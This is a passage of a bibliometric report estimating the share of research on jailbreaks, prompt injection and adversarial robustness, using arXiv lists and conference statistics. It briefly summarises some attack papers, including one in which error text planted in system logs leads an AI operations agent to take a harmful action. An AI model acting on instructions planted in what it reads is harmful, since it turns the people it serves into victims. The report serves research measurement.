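A high average can also hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose that 1% of the held-out papers on Carlini's list were about agents. The classifier ranks all the other entries perfectly, but it places the agent papers above only 80% of the papers from outside the list. The AUC would still be

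0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998

If papers on agents then grow to 20% of the field, the same weakness affects that whole share, and the published AUC does not show this.

The AUC measures agreement with Carlini's list, not how well the classifier finds every paper on adversarial robustness. If Carlini left out many papers on role-play jailbreaks because they didn't look like adversarial examples, the classifier has learned to leave them out too, and doing so would raise its AUC.

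The page's monthly totals fell from 289 papers in October 2025 to an average of 254 from November to June, and were 220 in July and 226 in August. Over roughly the same period, submissions to arXiv as a whole grew quickly. Part of the decline is probably seasonal, since many researchers post papers in October after submitting them to ICLR, and summers tend to be quieter. But the totals would also fall if the classifier were missing more and more papers as the field changed.

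The number of missing papers is hard to estimate. If the classifier found all of August's non-language papers but only half of those on language models, the true language-model share would be 63% rather than 46%. Reading a random sample of papers that scored between 10% and 40% would give a much better estimate. Waseda doesn't show those papers, but a similar classifier trained on Carlini's entries could score them.

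### Comparison with a survey of large models

*Safety at Scale*, a survey by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), gives a considerably higher figure. The first version, from February 2025, covered 390 papers, more than 60% of them about language models or diffusion models, which generate images. A later version covers 574 papers, 71% of them about language models, diffusion models or agents. Around 60% of the papers deal with attacks and the rest with defences.

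Most of the difference from the title counts comes from which papers are in the total. Ma and colleagues cover only large models, of six types: vision models, language models, two types of vision-language model, diffusion models and agents. Their survey therefore excludes papers about small image classifiers or malware detectors, which make up much of the Waseda list. The survey's 71% also includes diffusion models, which are classed as non-language models in the title counts, and leaves out vision-language models, which the title counts include.

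The title counts can be regrouped to resemble the survey by dropping small classifiers and detectors and keeping language models, retrieval systems, agents, image and video generators, vision-language models and large vision models. The first four groups then make up about three quarters of the remaining titles in both October and August. That is close to the survey's 71%, although the two sets of papers come from different periods and Ma and colleagues chose theirs for a review.

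So 46% and 71% are compatible. A figure like the survey's is useful for describing what researchers study when they attack large models. The Waseda list is the better guide to the language-model share of adversarial robustness as a whole, because that total has to include the older kinds of model.

### Are there fewer papers about images?

A subject's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers on it grows. For example, if a field publishes 100 papers on images and 10 on language models one year, and 150 on each a few years later, the share on images falls from 91% to 50%, while the number of image papers rises by half.

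There is no sign that research on image and other non-language models, the older part of adversarial robustness, has shrunk below its 2019 level. In 2019, when hardly anyone attacked language models, the whole field produced a little over one paper a day. In August 2026, the Waseda list had 3.7 papers a day on non-language models, or 1.6 with the 80% cutoff, which removes most of the doubtful cases. The comparison is rough because the Waseda list, which continues Carlini's, includes many papers on poisoned training data and other attacks that Carlini might have left out.

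Reviews of narrower subjects also point to growth followed by a plateau. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) reports that research on adversarial learning grew fivefold in about five years, up to 2023, and that most of it concerned images, audio and video, with less than a tenth on network-intrusion detectors. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that the number of papers on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as credit records, rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The review links the plateau to growing interest in threats to generative AI.

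The trend since late 2025 is less clear. The number of non-language titles fell by a third, from 169 in October 2025 to 114 in August 2026, while the number on language models fell by only 6%. These counts suggest that the language-model share rose because there were fewer papers on other topics, rather than more on language models. But October and August are at different points in the conference calendar, and the classifier is more likely to have missed language-model papers in August. Comparing October 2025 with October 2026 would remove the calendar difference but not the classifier problem.

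## Accepted papers at machine learning and language-processing conferences

Large conferences publish full lists of the papers they accept, so researchers can calculate the share on a given subject. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* does this for AI safety, using all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. Safety papers made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. About a third of all the safety papers are on subjects close to jailbreaks.

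### How the classification works

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper and put it in one of four classes:

- AI safety, which here means work on the most capable models and on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend)
- Truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- Ethics and fairness
- General capabilities, which takes in everything else

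The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to the paper. The team published the rubric, the instructions given to the model and the explanation it generated for each decision.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
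| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The earliest figures are too small to give a reliable growth rate. If the model wrongly classified 1 in 500 non-safety papers as safety papers, those errors would account for about 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 22 of the 999 in 2026. The true increase would be more than twice the 111-fold rise in the table. The same error rate would account for only 13 of the 101 safety papers in 2023, so growth since then is much more certain.

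### Conference growth and rising share

The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose by a factor of 3.7. The conferences themselves grew by a factor of 1.35, and safety's share of them by 2.7:

3.66 ≈ 1.35 × 2.72

The timing fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due that September, before the release, and papers for ICML 2023 were due the following January. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had at least most of a year to react.

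The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2025 figures. According to Silva, ICLR and ICML together accepted 7,033 papers in 2025, so the number they accepted grew by a factor of 1.70 in 2026. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, which suggests that about 430 of the 7,033 were on safety. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML grew by a factor of about 2.3 in 2026, whereas the table above seems to show growth of only a third.

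| Period | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | × 2.1 | × 1.32 | × 1.59 |
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.7 | × 1.35 | × 2.72 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 2.0 | × 1.38 | × 1.46 |
| 2025 to 2026 (ICLR and ICML, estimated) | × 2.3 | × 1.70 | × 1.37 |

On a logarithmic scale, safety research's rising share of accepted papers accounts for 77% of the growth in safety papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and about 37% in 2026. The share is still rising, but most of the growth in 2026 comes from conferences accepting more papers overall.

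Part of the rise in 2024 also reflects a general move towards language models. At ICLR, the keywords that Kostikova and colleagues used to find papers on language models matched 16% of papers in 2023 and 30% in 2024, an increase by a factor of 1.87. If ICML and NeurIPS changed at the same pace, and nearly all safety papers are about language models, then the 2.72-fold rise in safety's share splits further:

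2.72 ≈ 1.87 × 1.46

On these assumptions, safety's share of language-model research rose by a little under half in 2024. Both assumptions are rough, because some safety papers study other kinds of model and some papers that match the keywords are about something else.

### The subdomains closest to jailbreaks

Silva used nearly the same subdomains to study whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Among 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, Silva found 2,182 safety papers. The conferences were ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI (a general AI conference), ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and three smaller meetings on the ethics of AI.

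| Subdomain | What it covers | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work inside | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs chosen to cause failure | 298 | 127 |
| Red teaming | Finding ways to make models misbehave | 286 | 422 |
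| Safeguards | Filters and other protections | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for skills such as hacking | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for bad behaviour | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from models interacting | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people | 34 | 14 |
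| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of agents | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Containing models that may be untrustworthy | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Where AI is heading | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Whether models' own interests matter | 2 | 1 |

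(Silva has two further subdomains, with 91 papers on evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and 13 on auditing.)

Most jailbreak papers should fall under adversarial robustness, red teaming or safeguards. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 783 papers in these three categories combined, which is 34% of their safety papers and 1.4% of all their accepted papers. In Silva's count, the total is 673, or 31% of the safety papers.

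The two studies divide these papers very differently. The first has about as many papers on adversarial robustness as on red teaming, while Silva's has more than three red-teaming papers for every one on adversarial robustness. Different conferences may explain some of this, but many papers could reasonably go under either heading. For example, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested 17 published jailbreak attacks on nine language models, using 160 forbidden questions, and then tried the attacks against eight defences. It probably fits best under red teaming, but either of the other two subdomains would be defensible. The combined total for all three subdomains is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

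Silva also recorded each paper's methods, which avoids having to assign each paper to a single subdomain. About 21% of the safety papers, or roughly 470, involve designing attacks.

At least 669 of the 783 papers on adversarial robustness, red teaming and safeguards (85%) date from 2023 or later, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022. If these three subjects made up a third of safety papers every year, as they did overall, the conferences accepted about 35 papers on them in 2023, 125 in 2024, 250 in 2025 and 335 in 2026.

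The proportion probably wasn't constant, though. Silva reports that the group of subdomains covering attacks, defences, evaluations and alignment training rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% to 33%. The first group grew from about 6 papers to about 770. Over the whole period, 56% of its papers were on adversarial robustness, red teaming or safeguards, which suggests that the ten conferences accepted roughly 400 papers on these subjects in 2025, or 2% of their programmes, compared with six at most in 2020.

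### Who wrote the safety papers

The team behind the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS figures also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of specialist AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a listed organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%), a total that excludes the 45 retitled ICML papers. Nine papers are too few for a meaningful percentage, but the study's totals also point to a decline. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from all years had such a link, which leaves about 450 of 1,330 (34%) for 2019–2025. The team describes the decline as slight, but if these totals use the same criteria, the proportion in 2026 was less than half that of the earlier years.

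The team estimates that the list of safety organisations missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Most of the growth in safety papers has therefore come from researchers without links to safety organisations, who wrote 4 papers in 2019 and about 800 in 2026.

The top organisation depends on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that seems to have led it, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, has the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is probably too high, because the model too readily classified organisations other than companies as leaders. If a paper is credited to every organisation with at least one author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Among charitable funders,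 Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers and the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

These figures cover safety research as a whole, and the study doesn't break down authorship by subdomain. Jailbreak research may depend even less on specialised organisations, since anyone with access to a chatbot can do some of it.

### How reliable are the counts?

Silva found that safety papers made up 0.5% of accepted papers at the ten conferences in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. These shares are all within about 0.3 percentage points of those for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which supports the overall trend. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts, and both defined safety in terms of highly capable models and misalignment.

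To find out how much the choice of model mattered, Silva repeated the classification on a sample of papers with Gemma 4, a model from Google. The two models agreed on whether a paper was about either safety or ethics in 98% of cases. A member of Silva's team then read the 30 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with Gemma on 18, all of which DeepSeek had kept and the human would have dropped.

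Silva deliberately told DeepSeek to keep doubtful papers in a first round, then had a second DeepSeek model check how central safety was to each one. This check cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. The two language models agreed less often on how central safety was (85% of the time), so the exact totals are less certain than the growth. The ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS study scores how central safety is to each paper, but appears to count them all, including any with low scores.

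The definition of safety makes a much larger difference than the choice of model. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve venues and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged to be about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords. Silva found 1,882 papers that appeared in both studies and that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. In the first round, Silva classed only 27% of them as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

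According to Silva, many of the papers under reliability are about robustness, uncertainty or mathematical proofs that a model will behave correctly. Many of those under general machine learning use the word "safety" in another sense. For example, a paper on a robot that learns cautiously to avoid damaging itself is about safety in the everyday sense, not jailbreaks or misalignment.

#### Is research on images included?

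This boundary matters a great deal for adversarial robustness because most of the older work in that field is about images. Silva explicitly classes the robustness of ordinary image models as reliability and that of language models and agents as safety.

Most research on images also appears to fall outside the safety class for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. That class contained only 105 papers on all subjects from 2020 to 2022, while the 2021 computer vision survey covered more than 400 papers on attacks and defences, some of them from machine learning conferences.

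But the count probably includes some image papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subdomain at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone was writing about jailbreaks, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. In Silva's count, which excludes image papers, interpretability and monitoring already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020.

If so, the safety class slightly understates how fast research on attacks against language models has grown, because its starting figure includes older work on images. It also can't measure the growth of adversarial robustness research as a whole. A conference could accept twice as many papers on fooling image classifiers with little change in the number of safety papers.

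#### Rejected papers

The figures cover only accepted papers, so a change in reviewers' standards could look like a change in researchers' interests. But acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30% throughout. If safety papers were accepted at the same rates as other papers, changes in those rates could have multiplied the number of accepted safety papers by at most 1.5. A tenfold rise from 2023 to 2026 must therefore come mainly from researchers submitting more safety papers.

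### Language models at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL

Jailbreaks are attacks on language models, so language-processing conferences are an obvious venue for papers about them. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models had spread through computer science. They used a small version of Llama 3.1 that runs on a local machine to process the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 leading conferences.

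| Year | Papers on language models |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 |
| 2020 | 1,105 |
| 2021 | 1,595 |
| 2022 | 2,027 |
| 2023 | 3,854 |
| 2024 | 7,109 |

The early figures are this high because Xia and colleagues count models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that analyses text but doesn't chat. After ChatGPT's release, the number of papers nearly doubled each year. By 2024, more than 60% of papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL were about language models, compared with around 20% at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML and about 10% at computer vision conferences.

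Kostikova and colleagues' keyword matches show the change at individual conferences:

| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 28% | 42% | 77% |
| EMNLP | 38% | 56% | 81% |
| NAACL | 33% | not held | 68% |
| ICLR | 13% | 16% | 30% |

These percentages are higher than those of Xia and colleagues, partly because the counts include false matches. Kostikova and colleagues used Llama to screen the matching conference papers and found no mention of language models in 10% of them.

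By 2024, language models were already the main subject at the language-processing conferences. Few papers there were on other subjects, so a continued shift towards language models can't explain much of any further rise in the number of jailbreak papers. A large shift was still possible at the machine learning conferences, where many papers were on other subjects.

### Safety and jailbreak papers at language-processing conferences

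There doesn't seem to be a published yearly count of jailbreak papers at ACL, EMNLP or NAACL. ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) reports 8,360 submissions and 1,699 main-track papers, but the programme chairs give a number for only one subject, that year's special theme of how well models cope with unfamiliar data (128 submissions). One of the five panels was on the alignment of language models.

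Combining two studies gives a rough estimate of the number of safety papers at language-processing conferences. Silva found 1,255 safety papers in 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The other study found 744 at the first three, which leaves about 510 for AAAI and the language-processing conferences. If between 3% and 7% of AAAI's papers were on safety, then ACL, EMNLP and NAACL had about 290 to 415 safety papers among 4,200, or 7% to 10%. This estimate subtracts one study's count from another's, so small differences between their definitions could change it considerably.

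That share is somewhat higher than the 6.1% at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but far more of the papers at the language-processing conferences are about language models. Safety therefore probably makes up a smaller part of language-model research there than at the machine learning conferences. This fits with the themes Xia and colleagues single out at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, such as adapting models to new tasks, evaluating them and improving their reasoning.

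Kostikova and colleagues measured research on attacks more directly, although their conference papers also came from ICLR and several smaller venues. They found 2,387 papers from 2022 to 2024 that discussed the limitations of language models in some depth. Security, which includes jailbreaks, was a topic in fewer than 10% of the papers in most quarters, so there were probably fewer than 240 security papers in total. The share peaked at 15% in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but there were so few papers then that a handful could have produced the peak.

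Main-track counts miss a particularly large part of the work at these conferences. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL also publish Findings, a companion series for papers that passed review but didn't get a place in the main programme. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references, lists everything that the three conferences published in 2024 and 2025:

| Type of paper | Papers | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
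| Main track | 6,997 | 39% |
| Findings | 5,540 | 31% |
| Workshops | 4,249 | 24% |
| Other, such as demonstrations and industry papers | 1,056 | 6% |

Kostikova and colleagues include Findings papers, but Silva does not. In 2025 there were 3,266 Findings papers and 4,226 main-track papers. If about a third of safety papers at the language-processing conferences are on adversarial robustness, red teaming or safeguards, as at the machine learning conferences, the estimate above implies 95 to 140 such papers in the 2025 main tracks. Including Findings would raise that to about 170 to 250, if Findings papers cover the same mix of subjects.

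## Submissions and accepted papers at security conferences

Submissions to NDSS, one of the four leading security conferences, nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and machine learning has become its largest topic. Jailbreak research is a small part of that topic. The word "jailbreak" appears in the titles of 5 of the 265 papers that NDSS accepted for 2026 and none of the 316 main-track papers at CCS 2025.

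### Submissions to NDSS

NDSS received 694 submissions for its 2024 conference and 1,311 for 2025, according to slides by Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS’25 Statistics*. The 2025 conference had two deadlines, and the autumn one alone brought in more papers than the whole of the previous year:

| | Summer | Autumn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 365 | 946 | 1,311 |
| Accepted | 74 | 137 | 211 |
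| Acceptance rate | 20.3% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Desk rejections | 9 | 49 | 58 |

(A desk rejection is a rejection by the organisers without full review. These 58 papers are not part of the 1,311.)

In an article for NDSS (2025), programme co-chair Christina Pöpper offers one possible reason for the increase that is unrelated to AI. NDSS had just moved up to the top tier in Chinese conference rankings, which seems to have attracted many more submissions from China. Pöpper acknowledges that this is speculation. The United States had 97 accepted papers and China had 96.

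Growing interest in AI may also have contributed, but it probably can't explain the whole increase. NDSS received 617 more submissions in 2025 than in 2024, which is 47% of the 2025 total. If machine learning papers accounted for all of the growth, they would have made up at least 47% of submissions in 2025, even if there had been none in 2024. That share seems too high, because sessions on machine learning contained only 17% of the papers at CCS 2025. Even if machine learning papers were only half as likely to be accepted there as the average paper, they would have made up about a third of submissions. Submissions on other subjects probably grew at NDSS as well, as one would expect if the new ranking mattered.

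The increase gave reviewers a heavy workload. The 167 members of the programme committee wrote 3,629 reviews, or about 22 each, and posted 9,576 discussion comments. Pöpper warns that a committee of this size can't handle a doubling of submissions without writing worse reviews or doing an unreasonable amount of work, and suggests new ways of reviewing, stricter submission rules, and larger groups of reviewers with better incentives.

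NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, 26% more than for 2025, according to its list of accepted papers (NDSS, 2026). Only 194 papers were to be presented at the event, according to the same page, so a count based on the event programme would be much lower than one based on the list.

### What the largest topic includes

"ML/AI/LLM Security" was the largest topic at NDSS in 2025 among both accepted and rejected papers, followed by the analysis of software, firmware and hardware. Pöpper sees this as a sign that security researchers are turning to the problems created by generative AI. Machine learning did not have the highest acceptance rate, though, and Pöpper suggests that a fashionable subject may attract papers of mixed quality.

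This ranking is good evidence that machine learning is a major subject in security research, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the label also covers older kinds of models and all kinds of attacks. It could include papers on tricking an image classifier, stealing a model, or working out whose data a company used for training. If research on all of these grew while jailbreak research stayed the same, the topic would still move up the ranking.

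The CCS 2025 programme shows how broad such a topic can be. "Machine Learning and Security" had ten sessions with 54 papers. Seven titles mention language models or the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model), and one more mentions prompt injection. A few other papers concern systems built on language models without using these terms in their titles, such as one on protecting agents that operate a computer. Most of the papers are clearly about other subjects, including malware detection, face recognition, weather forecasting and running a model on encrypted data.

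ACM CCS's *Program Schedule Overview* (2025) also lists one session called "LLMs and Web Security". None of its three papers, listed in dblp's *32nd CCS 2025* (2025), is about jailbreaks. One uses a language model to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Another examines whether the bots behind language-model services obey websites' instructions to stay away, and the third tests how well language models can make sense of deliberately obscured JavaScript.

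### The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is even more selective than NDSS. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of its programme committee, gives these figures for the 2026 conference:

| | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 925 | 118 | 12.8% |
| Second cycle | 1,070 | 135 | 12.6% |
| Total | 1,995 | 253 | 12.7% |

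Submissions rose by 16% from the first cycle to the second. These figures don't separate papers by subject, but one reviewer reported that a "striking majority" of the 20 papers they read used AI, especially language models, as a core tool for finding unknown vulnerabilities. This was a clear change from the reviewer's earlier experience at CCS and USENIX Security. The sample is one person's set of papers, and organisers tend to assign papers to reviewers who know the subject, so the proportion across the conference may have been quite different.

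Low acceptance rates also inflate the number of submissions across the field, because researchers can send rejected papers to another conference. Suppose they submit 1,000 new papers to one of the four leading conferences, which accepts one in eight. If they then send the other 875 to a second conference, the two receive 1,875 submissions in total for only 1,000 papers. Adding up submissions from several security conferences therefore overstates how much research there is.

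The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 published a transparency report between the conference's two submission cycles. On its submission site, USENIX recommends the report to anyone curious about how the chairs run the conference and make decisions.

### Counting titles

Organisers' topics are so broad that searching the titles of accepted papers is a simple way to identify jailbreak research more closely. The counts below are this report's own and cover the NDSS 2026 list and the main-track papers in dblp's list for CCS 2025, leaving out posters, demonstrations and workshops. A search for "jailbreak" also finds "jailbreaking".

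| Words in the title | NDSS 2026 (265 papers) | CCS 2025 (316 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| "jailbreak" | 5 (1.9%) | 0 |
| "prompt injection" | 3 (1.1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| "red team" | 0 | 0 |
| "language model" | 7 (2.6%) | 9 (2.8%) |
| "LLM" but not "language model" | 30 (11.3%) | 9 (2.8%) |
| Any of these | 39 (14.7%) | 19 (6.0%) |

(NDSS gives its total as 265, but the list has 262 titles. Using the smaller number would change the shares by less than 0.2 percentage points.)

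NDSS has eight titles on jailbreaks or prompt injection, and CCS has one. If these nine papers had been distributed at random between the two conferences, NDSS would have received eight or more only about 1% of the time. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the titles don't show why it exists. NDSS 2026 took place a few months after CCS 2025, so some of the difference could be due to growth in this research. The two conferences may also attract different authors or have reviewers with different preferences.

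This comparison includes only one year of each conference, so it can't measure growth. Measuring growth would require applying the same search to earlier lists from the same conference. NDSS 2023 would be a natural starting point, because almost all of its papers were probably written before ChatGPT came out.

The eight NDSS papers make up 3.0% of the programme. That is close to the rough estimate of 2.8% for ICLR and ICML in 2026, or about 335 papers on adversarial robustness, red teaming and safeguards combined. The two figures measure different things, since the first is based on words in titles and the second on a language model's classification of safety papers. Still, there is no sign that jailbreaks take up a much larger share of the programme at security conferences.

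In absolute numbers, security conferences publish far fewer papers on jailbreaks than other peer-reviewed venues. NDSS 2026, the 2026 Symposium on Security and Privacy and CCS 2025 together accepted 834 papers. If papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection made up the same share at all three as at NDSS, there would be 25 of them, but the count for CCS suggests that the true number is lower.

### What title matching misses

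A title search for "language model" misses papers that use only "LLM", and the share it misses differs by conference. At NDSS, it finds 7 titles and misses 30, a recall of 19%, while at CCS it finds half. Language models appear in 14% of NDSS titles and 6% of CCS titles, but searching for the full phrase alone would make them look equally common at both.

Authors also have many ways to describe a jailbreak. The contents list for USENIX Security 2025, published by USENIX (2025), includes a session called "LLM Security and Attacks". None of its nine titles contains "jailbreak", "prompt injection" or "red team", but three are about failures of safety training:

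- *Mind the Inconspicuous* is about a hidden weakness in the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers.
- *Refusal Is Not an Option* is about making a model unlearn its safety training.
- *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* is about approximations in a model's internal calculations that can make it less safe.

Only the first seems to fit the usual definition of a jailbreak as an input. The other two involve changing the model or how it runs. A count of jailbreak papers could reasonably leave them out, but someone interested in how safety training fails would want all three.

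The first six sessions in that contents list have 54 papers. Only one has "jailbreak" in its title, and it is in a session on images. That paper concerns the safety filters of DALL·E, which generates pictures, so it is debatable whether it counts as a language-model jailbreak. In this small sample, searching titles for "jailbreak" therefore finds one doubtful case and misses at least one paper that probably belongs.

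NDSS has similar cases. *NeuroStrike* attacks individual neurons in safety-trained models, and *Q-MLLM* is a defence for models that process both text and images. Counting both would raise the number of NDSS papers on jailbreaks from five to seven, an increase of 40%.

Searching abstracts as well as titles would find more of the relevant papers, but not all of them. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, which USENIX accepted in the first cycle for 2026, describes an attack on AI agents that maintain computer systems. Attackers send requests that cause errors that leave misleading text in the system's logs, and an agent that reads the logs takes a harmful action. This closely resembles prompt injection, but the term appears in neither the title nor the abstract. *JailbreakScope*, on the same list, studies what happens inside five language models under seven kinds of jailbreak and would be easy to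 find by title.

Searches also return results that don't belong in the count. *Beyond Jailbreak*, one of the five NDSS matches, is about risks in applications built on language models, caused by unclear limits on what those applications can do. Its title suggests that these risks go further than jailbreaks, so a strict count might exclude it. At CCS, one of the matches for "language model" is a model of assembly language, the low-level code that processors run, built to detect programs that have been compressed or disguised. A search of the whole USENIX (2025) programme would also count two talks on red teaming, one of them about AI music generators, but both are invited talks rather than peer-reviewed papers.

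A larger problem is that many papers use language models to do something else. This is true of at least 12 of the 37 NDSS titles that mention language models or LLMs, and at least 7 of the 18 at CCS. These papers use language models to find bugs in industrial controllers, sort software patches, plan responses to cyberattacks or solve hacking puzzles, for instance. Even the rest are often about privacy, watermarks or censorship rather than jailbreaks. (One is a study of pitfalls in research on language-model security.)

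A reviewer's experience for the Symposium on Security and Privacy suggests that the number of security papers that involve LLMs but don't study attacks on them is growing quickly. If so, the number of security papers with "LLM" in the title could rise steeply even if no more researchers were studying attacks on language models. A count of such titles measures how common the technology has become in security research, and its growth is weak evidence of growth in jailbreak research unless someone counts the papers on attacks separately.

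### Rules for machine learning papers

USENIX Security has responded to this overlap with detailed rules on scope. For the 2027 conference, it allows papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection, as well as adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors and several attacks on privacy. But it describes itself as a "systems security venue" and requires machine learning papers to be relevant to systems security researchers. The organisers desk-reject papers they consider out of scope.

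Every paper on the security or privacy of machine learning must also have a threat model, which is a statement of what attack the authors have in mind. It has to cover four points:

- who the attackers are
- which parts of the system they can attack
- how general the attack is
- how practical it is

In a jailbreak paper, the attacker might be an ordinary customer who can only type messages to a chatbot, and the targets would be the model and any filter that checks its answers. The paper would then explain whether the same method works on other chatbots and how many attempts it takes. An attack that needs access to the model's internal calculations has a very different threat model, because customers of a commercial chatbot don't have that access.

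A paper on robustness is in scope only if it involves someone deliberately trying to make the system fail. A paper about users getting past a chatbot's safety training by misspelling certain words on purpose could qualify, but one about a chatbot giving worse answers when users make spelling mistakes would not.

These requirements probably affect where some jailbreak papers appear. A paper that shows a small improvement in success rate on a standard set of forbidden questions may have no realistic attacker in mind, and might do better at a machine learning or language-processing conference. The reviewer for the Symposium on Security and Privacy reports a similar emphasis there. Of the 20 papers this reviewer assessed, 2 were accepted. Many of the submissions treated the threat model as a formality, and most of those that had found real vulnerabilities were rejected, usually because they lacked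 a clear research question, threat model or method.

USENIX also has rules about which topic authors should choose. If a paper uses machine learning to solve a security problem, it belongs under that problem. USENIX gives examples from its past conferences:

| Subject of the paper | Topic |
|---|---|
| Detecting phishing websites with language models | Web security |
| Testing how well machine learning finds vulnerabilities in software | Software security |
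| Using language models to test systems by attacking them | Systems security |
| Comparing prompt injection attacks and defences | Security of machine learning |

Topic statistics from USENIX should be easier to interpret than those from NDSS, because papers that only use language models as a tool will be counted elsewhere. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, also separates the security of machine learning from its privacy. Nearly all jailbreak papers should fall under security, although they will share that topic with work on image classifiers and poisoned training data.

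Under USENIX's rules, a new attack on a machine learning system that detects phishing websites goes under web security, even if its method is a standard adversarial example, while an attack on a chatbot goes under machine learning. A count of adversarial robustness papers based on USENIX's topics would therefore leave out some of the older kinds of research and make language models look more dominant in the field than they are.

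### Rules to limit the number of papers

Some conferences also limit how many papers each author can submit, regardless of subject. USENIX allows at most seven per submission cycle in 2027, or 14 for the year. If someone exceeds the limit, the chairs keep the seven papers with the lowest submission numbers. USENIX listed the same limit among the main changes for its 2026 conference. The 2026 Symposium on Security and Privacy set its limit at six.

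A limit of seven papers could affect some of the most productive researchers. Several people have at least five papers on the NDSS 2026 list. At the 2025 acceptance rate of 16.1%, an average author would need about 31 submissions to get five accepted. Leading researchers probably have a much better success rate, but some may well submit more than 14 papers a year to a single conference. Unlike arXiv's cap, this limit counts each paper against every author, so co-authors can't avoid it by taking turns submitting.

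USENIX has other rules that discourage hasty or repeated submissions. Authors must register a paper a week before the deadline, with a final title, list of authors and choice of topics. They can't resubmit a paper rejected in the first cycle to the second cycle of the same conference. They may use AI tools to prepare a paper, but they are responsible for everything in it, and invented references or results can lead to a desk rejection. The chairs plan to check submissions with software that authors can also run themselves.

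| Rule at USENIX Security 2027 | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Seven submissions per author per cycle | All |
| Registration a week before the deadline | All |
| No resubmission from the first cycle to the second | All |
| Possible desk rejection for invented references | All |
| Threat model covering four required points | Security and privacy of machine learning |
| An attacker who deliberately causes the failure | Robustness of machine learning |
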